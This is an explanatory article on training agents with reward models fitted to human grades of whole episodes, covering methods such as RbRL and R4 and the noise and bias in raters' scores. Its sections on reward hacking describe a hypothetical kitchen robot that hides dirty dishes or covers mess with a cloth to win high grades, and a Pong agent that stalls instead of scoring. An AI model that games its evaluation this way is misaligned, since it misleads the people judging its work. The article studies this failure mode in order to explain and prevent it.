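# Learning a reward function from human scores of whole episodes, and how the agent can end up optimising the wrong objective

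## What does it mean to train an agent on scores people give its episodes?

Learning a reward function from human scores is a way to train an AI agent for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People watch each attempt, or look at its result, and score it on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. Developers fit a model, the reward function, to predict these scores, then train the agent to maximise the predicted score. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical signal. The method's known weakness is that the agent gets better at whatever the model rates highly, which may not be what the developers intended.

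Training on scores is useful because people can often judge a result more easily than they can specify or produce it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose feedback still helps. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes writing the goal by hand as informal trial and error, in which practitioners keep adjusting a formula until the agent behaves acceptably.

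### The basic terms, and a robot that cleans a kitchen

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean a kitchen. An *episode* is one complete run, from when the robot leaves its charging dock to when it returns. At each step the robot receives information about its situation (the *state*, for example camera images and joint positions) and takes an *action*, such as closing its gripper on a plate. The full record of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of it is a *segment*. The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, which gives a probability to each possible action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers.

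A *reward* is a number attached to a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds only about 0.37. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return, since the same policy can produce both good and poor episodes. In a video game the program supplies the reward as points, but a task in a kitchen has no built-in reward.

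So a person has to grade the result. In this example, the *rater* comes into the room after the robot has finished, looks at the counter, the sink and the floor, and gives a grade from 1 (no better than before) to 5 (clean). The rater has not watched the run and does not open the cupboards. This grade is a *graded score*, which is a number or category from a fixed scale that a person gives to one episode or segment without comparing it with another.

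Real projects use much the same arrangement. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) assembled videos of robot episodes with scores from 1 to 5. Their rubric covers only the final state of each episode. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement, and 5 means every requirement holds. The prompt for their scoring model, reprinted in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), includes the instruction to "judge only the final state".

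The *reward model* is the function that developers fit to the scores. They then train the agent to maximise the function's output. Some reward models, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, give one number for a whole episode. Others give a reward for every step, and the sum of those rewards represents the episode's quality.

### The training loop

With these pieces in place, training goes round a loop:

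1. The robot cleans the kitchen many times under its current policy, and the developers store the trajectories.
2. A rater grades some of these episodes.
3. The developers fit the reward model, adjusting it until its outputs agree with the grades as well as possible. There are several ways to do this, and they make different assumptions about what a grade means.
4. The robot runs again, now without a rater. The reward model scores each run, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high-scoring runs more probable.
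5. The changed policy produces episodes unlike the old ones. The rater grades some of them, and the developers fit the model again.

Step 3 is necessary because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can grade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. It estimates that using a separate reward model reduces the human input needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

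Some projects skip step 5. They collect all the grades first, fit the reward model once and train the agent against it (*offline* feedback), instead of grading new episodes as the agent changes (*online* feedback). This takes less work but can lead to bad behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered feedback only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Early in training, the agent had produced only some of the situations that matter, so the reward model captured only part of the goal.

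### Three quantities and the two gaps between them

The Pong result is easier to understand once three things that people tend to call "the reward" are kept apart.

The *intended objective* is what the designers want. For the kitchen robot, that means washed dishes, clean surfaces, food stored so that it keeps, and nothing broken. Nobody observes this objective directly. The *score* is what the rater writes down after looking round the room. The *reward model's output* is a number computed from the robot's recorded data, and only this number is used to train the policy.

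The table puts all three on the same 1 to 5 scale for four runs. The numbers are invented.

| Run | What the robot did | Intended objective | Rater's score | Reward model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Washed the dishes, wiped the counter, left one greasy pan | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | Pushed the dirty dishes into a cupboard, wiped the counter | 1 | 5 | 4.7 |
| C | Spread a white cloth over dishes and crumbs | 1 | 2, had anyone graded it | 4.9 |
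| D | Moved two cups and stopped | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The total error of the reward model splits into two parts:

output − intention = (score − intention) + (output − score)

For run B this is 3.7 = 4 − 0.3. Nearly all the error comes from the gap between intention and score, because the rater could not see the dishes and the model learned the rater's mistake. For run C it is 3.9 = 1 + 2.9, and most of the error comes from the gap between score and model. A person would have noticed the cloth, but no graded run contained one, and white cloth looks like a clean counter in the camera images.

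Most of the literature on human feedback assumes that people's scores don't fully capture what they want the agent to do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models, Lambert assumes that developers cannot model human rewards precisely, and calls the data they collect from people a proxy signal. Raters have blind spots, and they also score inconsistently, which adds noise.

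The gap between people's scores and the reward model's predictions is easier to measure, because researchers can hold back some graded episodes and check the predictions against them. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of labelling models from NVIDIA, reports that its reward model differs from the human-verified grade by an average of 0.40 of a point over 2,831 robot episodes. The average error is 0.55 for the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for the best model of Lee and colleagues. These averages conceal some large errors. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes an episode in which a robot was told to put an onion into the big pot, but left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct grade was 1, and the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5. *TrustRoboReward* promotes a competing model, so this is a picked example, but this kind of error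 matters because a policy trained on those grades would have no reason to move the onion.

Lee and colleagues tested how this gap affects a real robot. They trained a robot arm on two tasks, once with a person judging each episode and once with each of two reward models, and then ran 20 trials per condition. On moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the starting policy succeeded 5% of the time. Training on the person's judgement raised this to 75%, training on their own reward model to 50%, and training on Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to 10%. On opening a drawer, the success rate started at 10% and rose to 90%, 80% and 45% respectively. The less accurate reward model produced the less successful robot on both tasks, though 20 trials is a small number. The person also judged each episode as a success or failure while the models scored it from 1 to 5, so prediction error may not explain the whole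 difference between training on the person's judgement and training on the models' scores.

### What optimisation does to the gaps

If developers used the reward model only to measure a finished robot, some of its outputs would be too high and others too low, and over many runs these errors would partly cancel. Developers can't rely on this during training, because the algorithm makes high-output runs more common. It does so whether the output is high because the kitchen is clean, because the rater would overrate the run, or because the model overrates it. In the table, training favours run C, which has the largest total error.

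Suppose the developers notice the cloth, have the rater grade a few such runs, and refit the reward model. Its score for run C falls to about 2, so B is now the best-scoring run. More grading won't correct B's score, because the rater gives B a 5 every time. Additional grades bring the reward model closer to the rater, which helps only where the rater is right.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, *reward hacking* means obtaining high reward by behaviour that does not serve the intended objective, as in runs B and C. It requires no cunning from the agent, because the algorithm raises the probability of whatever behaviour scored well. The underlying fault is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the intended objective and the objective the agent trains on, or between how scores arise and how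 the model assumes they arise. A model is misspecified in the second way if, for example, it assumes the grade reflects the whole run when the rater saw only the room afterwards.

The damage often comes late, and at first the robot may really clean better, because washing dishes is an easy way to raise the reward model's output. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which that output still rises while performance on the intended objective falls. Observing it requires a way to measure that performance, so in experiments researchers use a known function, the *gold reward*, in place of the intended objective. In the Pong experiment, the gold reward was the true game score.

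They also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy's behaviour from that of the starting policy, usually *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). For a single decision, this is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the starting policy hides a dirty plate 1% of the time and washes it otherwise. Training that raises hiding to 50% gives a divergence of about 1.6 (with natural logarithms), and raising it to 99% gives about 4.5. A robot that starts out incompetent has to change a lot, so a large divergence is not bad in itself, but it does mean that the robot's episodes are less like those the rater has graded.

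### Grades, comparisons and a short history

Researchers have gone back and forth over what to ask people for, partly because of the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. *Ordinal* information shows which of two things is better, and *cardinal* information also shows by how much. If three episodes receive scores of 2, 3 and 5, the ordinal information is only their ranking. Treating the scores as cardinal assumes that the step from 3 to 5 is twice the step from 2 to 3, which the rater may not have intended. This assumption matters in reinforcement learning because the agent is trained to maximise an average. A robot that always earns a 3 has the same mean score as one that earns 1 and 5 equally often, but they are equally good only if the step from 1 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 5.

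*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, an early system of this family. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learned to predict this signal for each action and took the action with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games to do so. Knox and Stone distinguished the predicted feedback, which the agent maximises, from the true objective, and they evaluated their agents by the game's own score.

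In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had an expert give numerical ratings to a robot's whole attempts at grasping. They fitted a reward model to the ratings and trained the policy on it, asking for a new rating only when the model was uncertain enough. They accepted that people judge better in relative than in absolute terms, but argued that ratings can carry more information. Ranking a new attempt against the previous best conveys one bit, while psychological experiments put human capacity at 1.6 to 3.9 bits per judgement for simple stimuli. They also limited the KL divergence between successive policies, because the reward model was reliable only near the attempts it had data on.

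In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores, mainly because people's comparisons were more consistent. They showed people two clips of one or two seconds and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons, given in under an hour. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward, which removed human error. On the simulated robots this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games neither method was consistently better.

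Comparisons then became the standard, but White, Wu and colleagues returned to grades in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They objected that someone comparing two bad clips can say which is less bad, but not that both are bad. In a study with 20 participants, people gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. However, they were labelling clips of one or two seconds as good or bad, so the result is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to grade a long episode on a five-point scale. Kharyal and colleagues followed in 2026 with a method that uses only the order of the grades.

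In robotics, people now routinely grade whole episodes. Leng and colleagues note that on real robots a person labels each episode. They trained their reward model, partly on episode outcomes and human rubric grades, to take over this labelling, and NVIDIA uses the wider labelling system to train its GR00T robot models. With language models, where the episode is a response or a conversation, comparisons are more usual, but grades are also used. *HelpSteer2-Preference* discusses data in which people rated each response separately on a five-point scale, and points out that two responses can both receive a 3 while one is still preferable. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 judgements, including both grades and comparisons. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, piloted a 1 to 5 scale and found that over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5.

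## How is a reward function fitted to graded scores?

To fit a reward model, developers choose a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's outputs disagree more with the rater's grades, and adjust the model until the loss is small. Methods differ in how they define disagreement. Suppose a rater gave a run of the kitchen robot a 4 and the model's output for it is 3.4. One method treats this as an error of 0.6. Another checks whether 3.4 falls in the range of outputs that corresponds to a grade of 4. A third checks only that the model ranks the run above those graded 3. Each loss relies on an assumption about how people arrive at a grade, and some of these assumptions conflict.

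### Regression on the number

The simplest method takes the grade literally. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use it for ratings from 1 to 10. Their reward model gives each step a reward r̂, and the loss for a segment of T steps is

(grade − (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T))²

averaged over all the rated segments. A run with grade 4 whose step rewards add up to 3.4 contributes 0.36. The loss constrains only the sum, so many ways of dividing the 4 points among the steps fit equally well.

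Regression treats grades as numbers with equal steps between them. It also assumes that a 3 means the same thing regardless of who gives it or when. Because regression fits averages, if runs that the model can't distinguish get a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half, the output with the smallest loss is 3, even though nobody gave that grade.

These are strong assumptions, but regression has done well in practice, at least with language models. The usual alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which learns from comparisons and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two answers' rewards. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added comparisons to an existing set of rated answers so that both methods could train on the same answers. It then combined the two methods in a model that scored 94.1 on the benchmark RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October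 2024. Using the same data, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression beat Bradley–Terry by a large margin, whereas earlier work had found little difference for models of about 70 billion parameters. Testing the methods on these data is not quite fair, because the comparisons leave out pairs of answers that annotators could not tell apart, which basic Bradley–Terry training cannot use.

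There is less evidence for robots. A fixed scale should at least reduce the wide variation in rewards that probably hurt regression in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments and concluded that comparisons have no general advantage over the other kinds. But their ratings came from a program that divided the range of returns into ten bands of equal width. The steps between ratings were therefore equal by construction, so the test cannot show how well regression works when a person's steps are unequal.

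### Ordered categories with thresholds

A more cautious assumption is that the rater forms an impression of quality on some continuous inner scale, and reports only which category the impression falls in. Statisticians call the corresponding method ordinal regression. It places thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … on the scale and usually estimates them together with the reward model. The impression also contains some random error. With one common choice of error distribution, the logistic, the probability that the rater gives grade j or lower is

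P(grade ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bⱼ − R)/s))

where R is the predicted return and s is the typical size of the error. Take three grades (0, 1 and 2), with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 and s = 0.1. An episode with a return of 0.6 then has a 5% chance of the lowest grade, 68% of the middle one and 27% of the highest. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater actually gave, so the fitting moves returns and thresholds to make the observed grades probable.

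This method no longer assumes that grades are equally spaced, so the band for "good" can be three times as wide as the band for "neutral". It still assumes that the thresholds stay the same while the rater scores the episodes.

*ROIAL* (2020) applied the idea to people using a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the legs. Each way of walking has a hidden value to the user, who gives it one of several ordered labels and sometimes compares it with the previous one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which presents the same algorithm, notes that a label such as "good" does not distinguish between the walks that receive it, so the finer detail has to come from the comparisons. A recent version for language models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), learns the thresholds together with the reward on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Its annotators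 mark how much better one answer is than another, so it is only indirect evidence about grades for single episodes.

### Class boundaries: rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues call their method rating-based reinforcement learning, or RbRL. It resembles ordinal regression but uses a different formula for the probabilities and sets the thresholds by counting. The reward model first adds up the discounted rewards of each rated segment. RbRL then rescales these returns so that the lowest in the data set is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide this range into n bands, one for each grade, or *class*. For a segment with rescaled return R, the probability of class i is

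Qᵢ = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative when R lies inside the band and positive when it lies outside, so the band that contains R always gets the highest probability. The constant k represents how consistent the rater is, and a larger k puts more of the probability on that band. The calculation below uses three classes, with boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, k = 10 and R = 0.6.

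| Class | Band | (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) | exp(−10 × product) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("bad") | 0 to 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 ("neutral") | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.03 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 2 ("good") | 0.7 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

RbRL sets the boundaries to match the proportion of segments the rater gave each grade. If a rater has called three of ten segments bad, four neutral and three good, RbRL sorts the ten predicted returns from lowest to highest and puts the first boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth. A strict rater therefore gets different boundaries from a generous one. As in ordinal regression, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's grade, which is 0.48 if the rater called this segment neutral.

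This loss can keep changing R even when R already lies in the correct band. Its slope with respect to R is 2k(M − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the midpoint of the band for the grade the rater gave and M is the average of all the midpoints, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In the example, R is 0.6, which is already in the correct band, neutral. But M is 0.58 and the neutral band's midpoint is 0.5, so the fitting lowers R until it reaches 0.5, where "bad" and "good" are equally probable.

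White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues both describe this as a pull towards the midpoint of every band, which is approximately right only for classes in the middle of the scale. For the lowest class, M is always above the midpoint, so the pull continues down to 0, and for the highest class it continues up to 1. In the example, the probability of "good" is 0.74 at the midpoint of its band and 0.89 at 1. In all three classes, the loss pulls segments with the same grade towards a single value.

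Squeezing values towards the middle of a band can rule out the rater's true reward function. Suppose three neutral segments are truly worth 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 to the rater. These values all fall in the neutral band, so they match the grades perfectly, and with these boundaries their average loss is 0.52. A reward model that gives all three segments a value of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.40, so minimising the loss favours that model even though it erases real differences between the segments. Kharyal and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to prove that the rater's true reward function does not always minimise RbRL's loss.

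Their proof assumes that grades contain no noise. If the rater does waver as the formula describes, a segment worth 0.65 gets "neutral" about 56% of the time and "good" about 39% of the time. Over many grades of similar segments, the opposing pulls then balance at 0.65, so the true value fits best. Ordinal regression has the same property, because the probability of a middle grade is also highest at the centre of its band. The objection is therefore strongest when the rater is consistent but the model treats the grades as noisy. White and colleagues acknowledge the practical side of this objection, that RbRL does not try to distinguish segments with the same rating.

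### How many classes?

A longer scale would let the rater draw finer distinctions. Whether this helps RbRL seems to depend on the task. White and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, with 1,000 and 2,000 simulated grades respectively. On Walker, more classes gave better results, and with five or six classes RbRL beat a method that learns from comparisons. On Quadruped, RbRL beat comparisons with two or three classes and got worse as the number rose. Later figures come from Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, who report RbRL's average return over 10 runs:

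| Number of classes | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 633 | 454 |
| 4 | 606 | 308 |
| 5 | 723 | 228 |
| 6 | 798 | 200 |

White and colleagues suspected that the poor results on Quadruped came from the simulated rater's class boundaries, which they had set by dividing the largest possible range of reward into equal parts. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point instead to unbalanced data. The rater gives most grades early in training, when the agent behaves almost at random, so some classes end up with few examples.

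The Quadruped result may not be stable. When Rose and colleagues varied k from 0.1 to 10, six classes beat two on Quadruped at every value. At k = 1, the return was 478 with six classes, with a standard error of 138, and 149 with two. They also found that changing the activation function (the simple curve applied inside each unit of a neural network) more than doubled the return with two classes on Cheetah, another simulated robot. If a routine setting has an effect this large, a trend over four class counts in one implementation is weak evidence about the best length for a rating scale.

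In a smaller test, one of RbRL's authors graded Cheetah segments on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, and the authors suggest that people find it hard to attach a clear meaning to each step of a long scale. In the 20-person study, agents trained from ratings did as well as or better than those trained from comparisons on Cheetah and Swimmer. That study used only two classes, so it hardly tests the formula for longer scales.

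### Ranks instead of values: R4

A reward function can be fitted without assuming that a grade corresponds to any particular range of values. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this by turning each pair of scored episodes into a comparison. The gap between the two scores determines only the reward model's target probability that the higher-scored episode is better. This target is 94% for scores of 3 and 4 out of 10, and 99% for scores of 3 and 8.

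In tests with a simulated rater, this method matched or beat PEBBLE, a well-known method that learns from comparisons, with less than a third as many judgements. But each score covered a whole episode of 300 steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps, so the rater saw about as much behaviour in total with either method. In a very small test with human users, the method learned a good policy for pressing a button from about 300 scores.

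Kharyal and colleagues compare one episode from every class at once. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), repeats these steps:

1. Draw one episode at random from each class.
2. Add up the discounted rewards that the model predicts for each episode.
3. Rank the episodes by these returns, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Compute the average squared difference between rank and grade, (1/n) Σ (rankᵢ − gradeᵢ)², and adjust the model to reduce it.

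Suppose three episodes have grades 1, 2 and 0, and the model's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The model ranks the best episode correctly but swaps the other two. The loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 = 2/3, and it falls to zero when the model ranks all three correctly.

Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so a small change in the model usually leaves them unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust it. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the soft ranking gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Each update averages over 64 draws of episodes, because a single draw can push the model in the wrong direction.

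R4 assumes that an episode with a higher grade is better than one with a lower grade. It assumes nothing about how much better, or about how episodes with the same grade compare. The three neutral segments can keep their values of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, as long as every bad segment scores below them and every good one scores above them. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, when the grades are noise-free, the loss rules out exactly those reward functions that put some pair of differently graded episodes in the wrong order. A rater can also split or merge grades during training as the agent improves.

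Real grades contain noise, and the paper briefly analyses its effect. For an episode whose grade c varies around an average μ, the expected loss is (rank − μ)² plus the variance of c. The model cannot affect the variance, so it minimises the loss by bringing the rank close to μ. This recovers the right order as long as better episodes get higher grades on average, even if individual grades are often wrong. A rater who consistently overrates a bad kind of run, like the one who never opens the cupboards, violates that condition. The analysis ignores the randomness from drawing episodes according to their noisy grades.

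#### The offline and online tests

In the offline tests, the reward models trained once on a fixed set of episodes, with simulated grades in four or six classes of equal size. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, then trained an agent on each reward model, with five runs per condition. On Reacher, where a jointed arm moves to a target, the final return was −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with RbRL (closer to zero is better). On Half Cheetah, it was 3,638 with R4 and 1,746 with RbRL. On the Inverted Double Pendulum, the final returns were close, but R4 learned faster. The paper's text reports that R4 was ahead on all three tasks with p < 0.03, but the lowest p-value for Reacher in the detailed results is 0.040. With so few runs, R4's offline advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

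A separate test moved some of the pendulum grades up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its grades altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. The margin is large, but the test used only the smallest possible grading errors.

In the online experiments, the simulated rater graded new segments as the agent learned. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA), giving each the same number of judgements. The table shows average final returns.

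| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 has the highest average on five of the six tasks, and on the two Quadruped tasks it is statistically level with RbRL. The other gaps look decisive but may somewhat overstate R4's advantage. RbRL's return of 77 on a Walker task is far below the 606 to 798 that its own developers report on Walker. The set-ups differ, but RbRL probably performed below its best here. R4 also had a special schedule for collecting grades and its own way of choosing segments, although it did comparably well without them on two of the three tasks where this was tested. Its simulated rater could use as many as 16 grades at the start of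 training on Walker and about 10 later, which is much finer than a five-point scale.

The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than every rival on three tasks, but at its own threshold of p < 0.0125, the detailed results support this only for Humanoid. Overall, the tests give good reason to prefer R4 to RbRL when grades follow the true order of the episodes, but they are less informative about how large R4's advantage would be over a well-tuned RbRL.

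On Cheetah, PEBBLE's reward model matched the true reward's ranking of episodes more closely than R4's did (0.88 versus 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match), but R4 trained the better agent.

### Combining classification and regression

RbRL's loss treats grading as classification, and its developers have since added regression back in. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, assume that people do both things when they grade. They choose a category, and they also judge how far the behaviour is from some inner standard. The method keeps RbRL's loss and adds a squared error between the predicted return and a target computed from the grade:

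target = log(1 + α Σ y)

Here y is the class, counted from 0, and the sum includes it once for every step of the segment. With their setting of α = 0.5 and a segment of 50 steps, classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 get targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the worst class and the next is almost five times as large as the gap after it. This is a much stronger assumption about the rater than equal spacing, and the stated reason for the logarithm is numerical stability, not evidence about how people grade.

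The combined loss has two adjustable weights, λ_c for classification and λ_r for regression:

L = L_c / (2λ_c²) + log λ_c + L_r / (2λ_r²) + log λ_r

Training fits these weights together with the reward model. For a given value of L_c, the best choice is λ_c² = L_c, and the same holds for regression, so the part with the smaller error gets the larger weight. Each weight measures how easily the model can fit that part of the loss, though Wu and colleagues interpret it as the model's confidence in that part. The weights do not show which kind of judgement the rater was making.

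The experiments covered six simulated tasks with two to six classes, 2,000 simulated grades and 10 runs for each setting. The method consistently beat RbRL, and in most cases it also beat versions with equal weights or only one of the two losses. With a suitable number of classes, it even beat an agent trained directly on the true reward, which is possible because a learned reward can be easier to learn from. But the suitable number differed between tasks and would be hard to find without access to the true reward.

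### Simulated raters and real ones

Most of these robot results come from simulated grades. A program computed every grade in the experiments of Metz and colleagues and Rose and colleagues, the tests of the combined method, the Walker and Quadruped tests by White and colleagues, and R4's offline and online tests. It added up the task's known reward over each segment and assigned a grade according to the band the total fell in. Simulated grades make large experiments easy to run and repeat, and they isolate the effect of the loss.

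A simulated rater also removes most of what makes human grades difficult. The same reward function both produces the grades and measures the finished agent, so the grades match the intended objective except for rounding and any noise the researchers add. The simulated rater has access to everything that counts towards the reward. Fatigue and shifting standards affect its grades only if someone programs them in, and every grade reflects the sum of the rewards rather than just the ending. Such tests can show that one method recovers a known reward from coarse grades better than another, but not that people's grades have the structure the method assumes or that the resulting agent does what a person wanted. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed for learning from comparisons between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than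 their authors.

Their own test with people had eight participants, of whom seven graded clips of Reacher and six graded clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The Reacher clips were complete episodes of 50 steps, and the Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps. Participants chose how many grades to use, could add a lower grade if they saw a worse clip, and could skip a clip if unsure. The researchers took 100 grades from each person for each robot, fitted five reward models to them and trained an agent on each.

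The human grades were quite unlike the simulated ones. People used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. R4 still outperformed RbRL, with average returns of −27.7 against −44.6 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper (p < 0.006 for both). On Reacher, agents trained from human grades did only slightly worse than agents trained from simulated ones.

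This is the best evidence so far that a ranking loss can cope with the irregular way people use a scale. But the study was small, and six of its eight participants specialised in machine learning, reinforcement learning or other areas of AI. Participants had also read instructions describing good behaviour, for example that slow, controlled arm movements are better than fast, unstable ones. The researchers measured success by the environment's built-in reward, so where a participant's grades departed from that reward, following the grades could only lower the agent's score.

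## How consistent are people's scores, and what do they refer to?

The methods for fitting a reward model treat a person's score as a measure of how good an episode was. But people make mistakes when they score, and they may also be scoring something other than the episode, such as how much the agent has improved since they last saw it.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a run of the kitchen robot deserves a 4, but a tired rater gives it a 3 and another rater overlooks a stain and gives it a 5. Such errors are *noise* if they vary independently from one rating to the next and cancel out on average. If their typical size (the standard deviation) is σ, the average of n independent ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 1.2 grades, the standard error for nine ratings is 1.2/3 = 0.4 of a grade.

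Now suppose a shiny counter impresses all the raters, and each of them adds half a grade for it. This is *bias*, an error that the raters share, and averaging leaves it whole. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus σ²/n:

| Ratings averaged | Squared error from noise | Squared error from bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 1.30 grades |
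| 9 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 grades |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 grades |

Regression fits averages, so nine similar runs with one rating each are about as informative as one run with nine ratings, and with enough data the noise mostly averages out. But if raters consistently give an extra half grade for a shiny counter, the model learns that too, and training then favours polishing the counter over scrubbing the pan. This bias does harm because it favours some runs over others. If raters added half a grade to every episode, the differences between episodes would stay the same, and the same policy would still have the highest average grade.

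If everyone grades a random mix of runs, differences in raters' strictness add noise to the scores. Developers can remove much of it by *standardising*, which means subtracting each rater's average grade and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's grades. But if a strict rater grades only the evening runs, the strictness becomes a bias, and the reward model may learn to associate evening light with a dirty kitchen. Standardising isn't a safe fix in that case, because it would also erase any real difference between evening and daytime runs.

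### How far raters agree

Researchers can estimate noise without knowing the right grade by having several people grade the same items. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) did this for machine translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They used 800 English translations, two for each of 400 German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen university students graded the translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared them in pairs. A quarter of the translations came up twice, which showed how consistent each student was.

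Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between students, alpha was 0.23 for grades and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardising each student's grades raised it to 0.28, so the students had probably been using different parts of the scale. They agreed more with their own earlier answers, at 0.40 for grades and 0.51 for comparisons, though the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent graders raised agreement between students on standardised grades to 0.51.

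An alpha of 0.23 is low, but averaging many grades gives a much more reliable score. If 0.23 is the reliability of a single grade, the Spearman–Brown formula, nα / (1 + (n − 1)α), gives a reliability of only 0.37 for the average of two grades, but 0.83 for the average of 16.

Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to learn from ratings, in which users of an e-commerce site had given 148,000 ratings of one to five stars to translations of about 70,000 product titles, or about two per title. Training on these ratings failed, while similar methods succeeded with simulated ratings in the same domain, so the researchers blamed the unreliability of the users' ratings. The ratings may have been very noisy. They may also have reflected something other than the translation, such as the user's opinion of the product, and more ratings would not have fixed that.

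Newer figures for language models show that agreement depends on the wording of the instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images and text, three experts judged whether each answer was correct. They were unanimous 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. Random guessing would make them unanimous 25% of the time. Agreement on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%.

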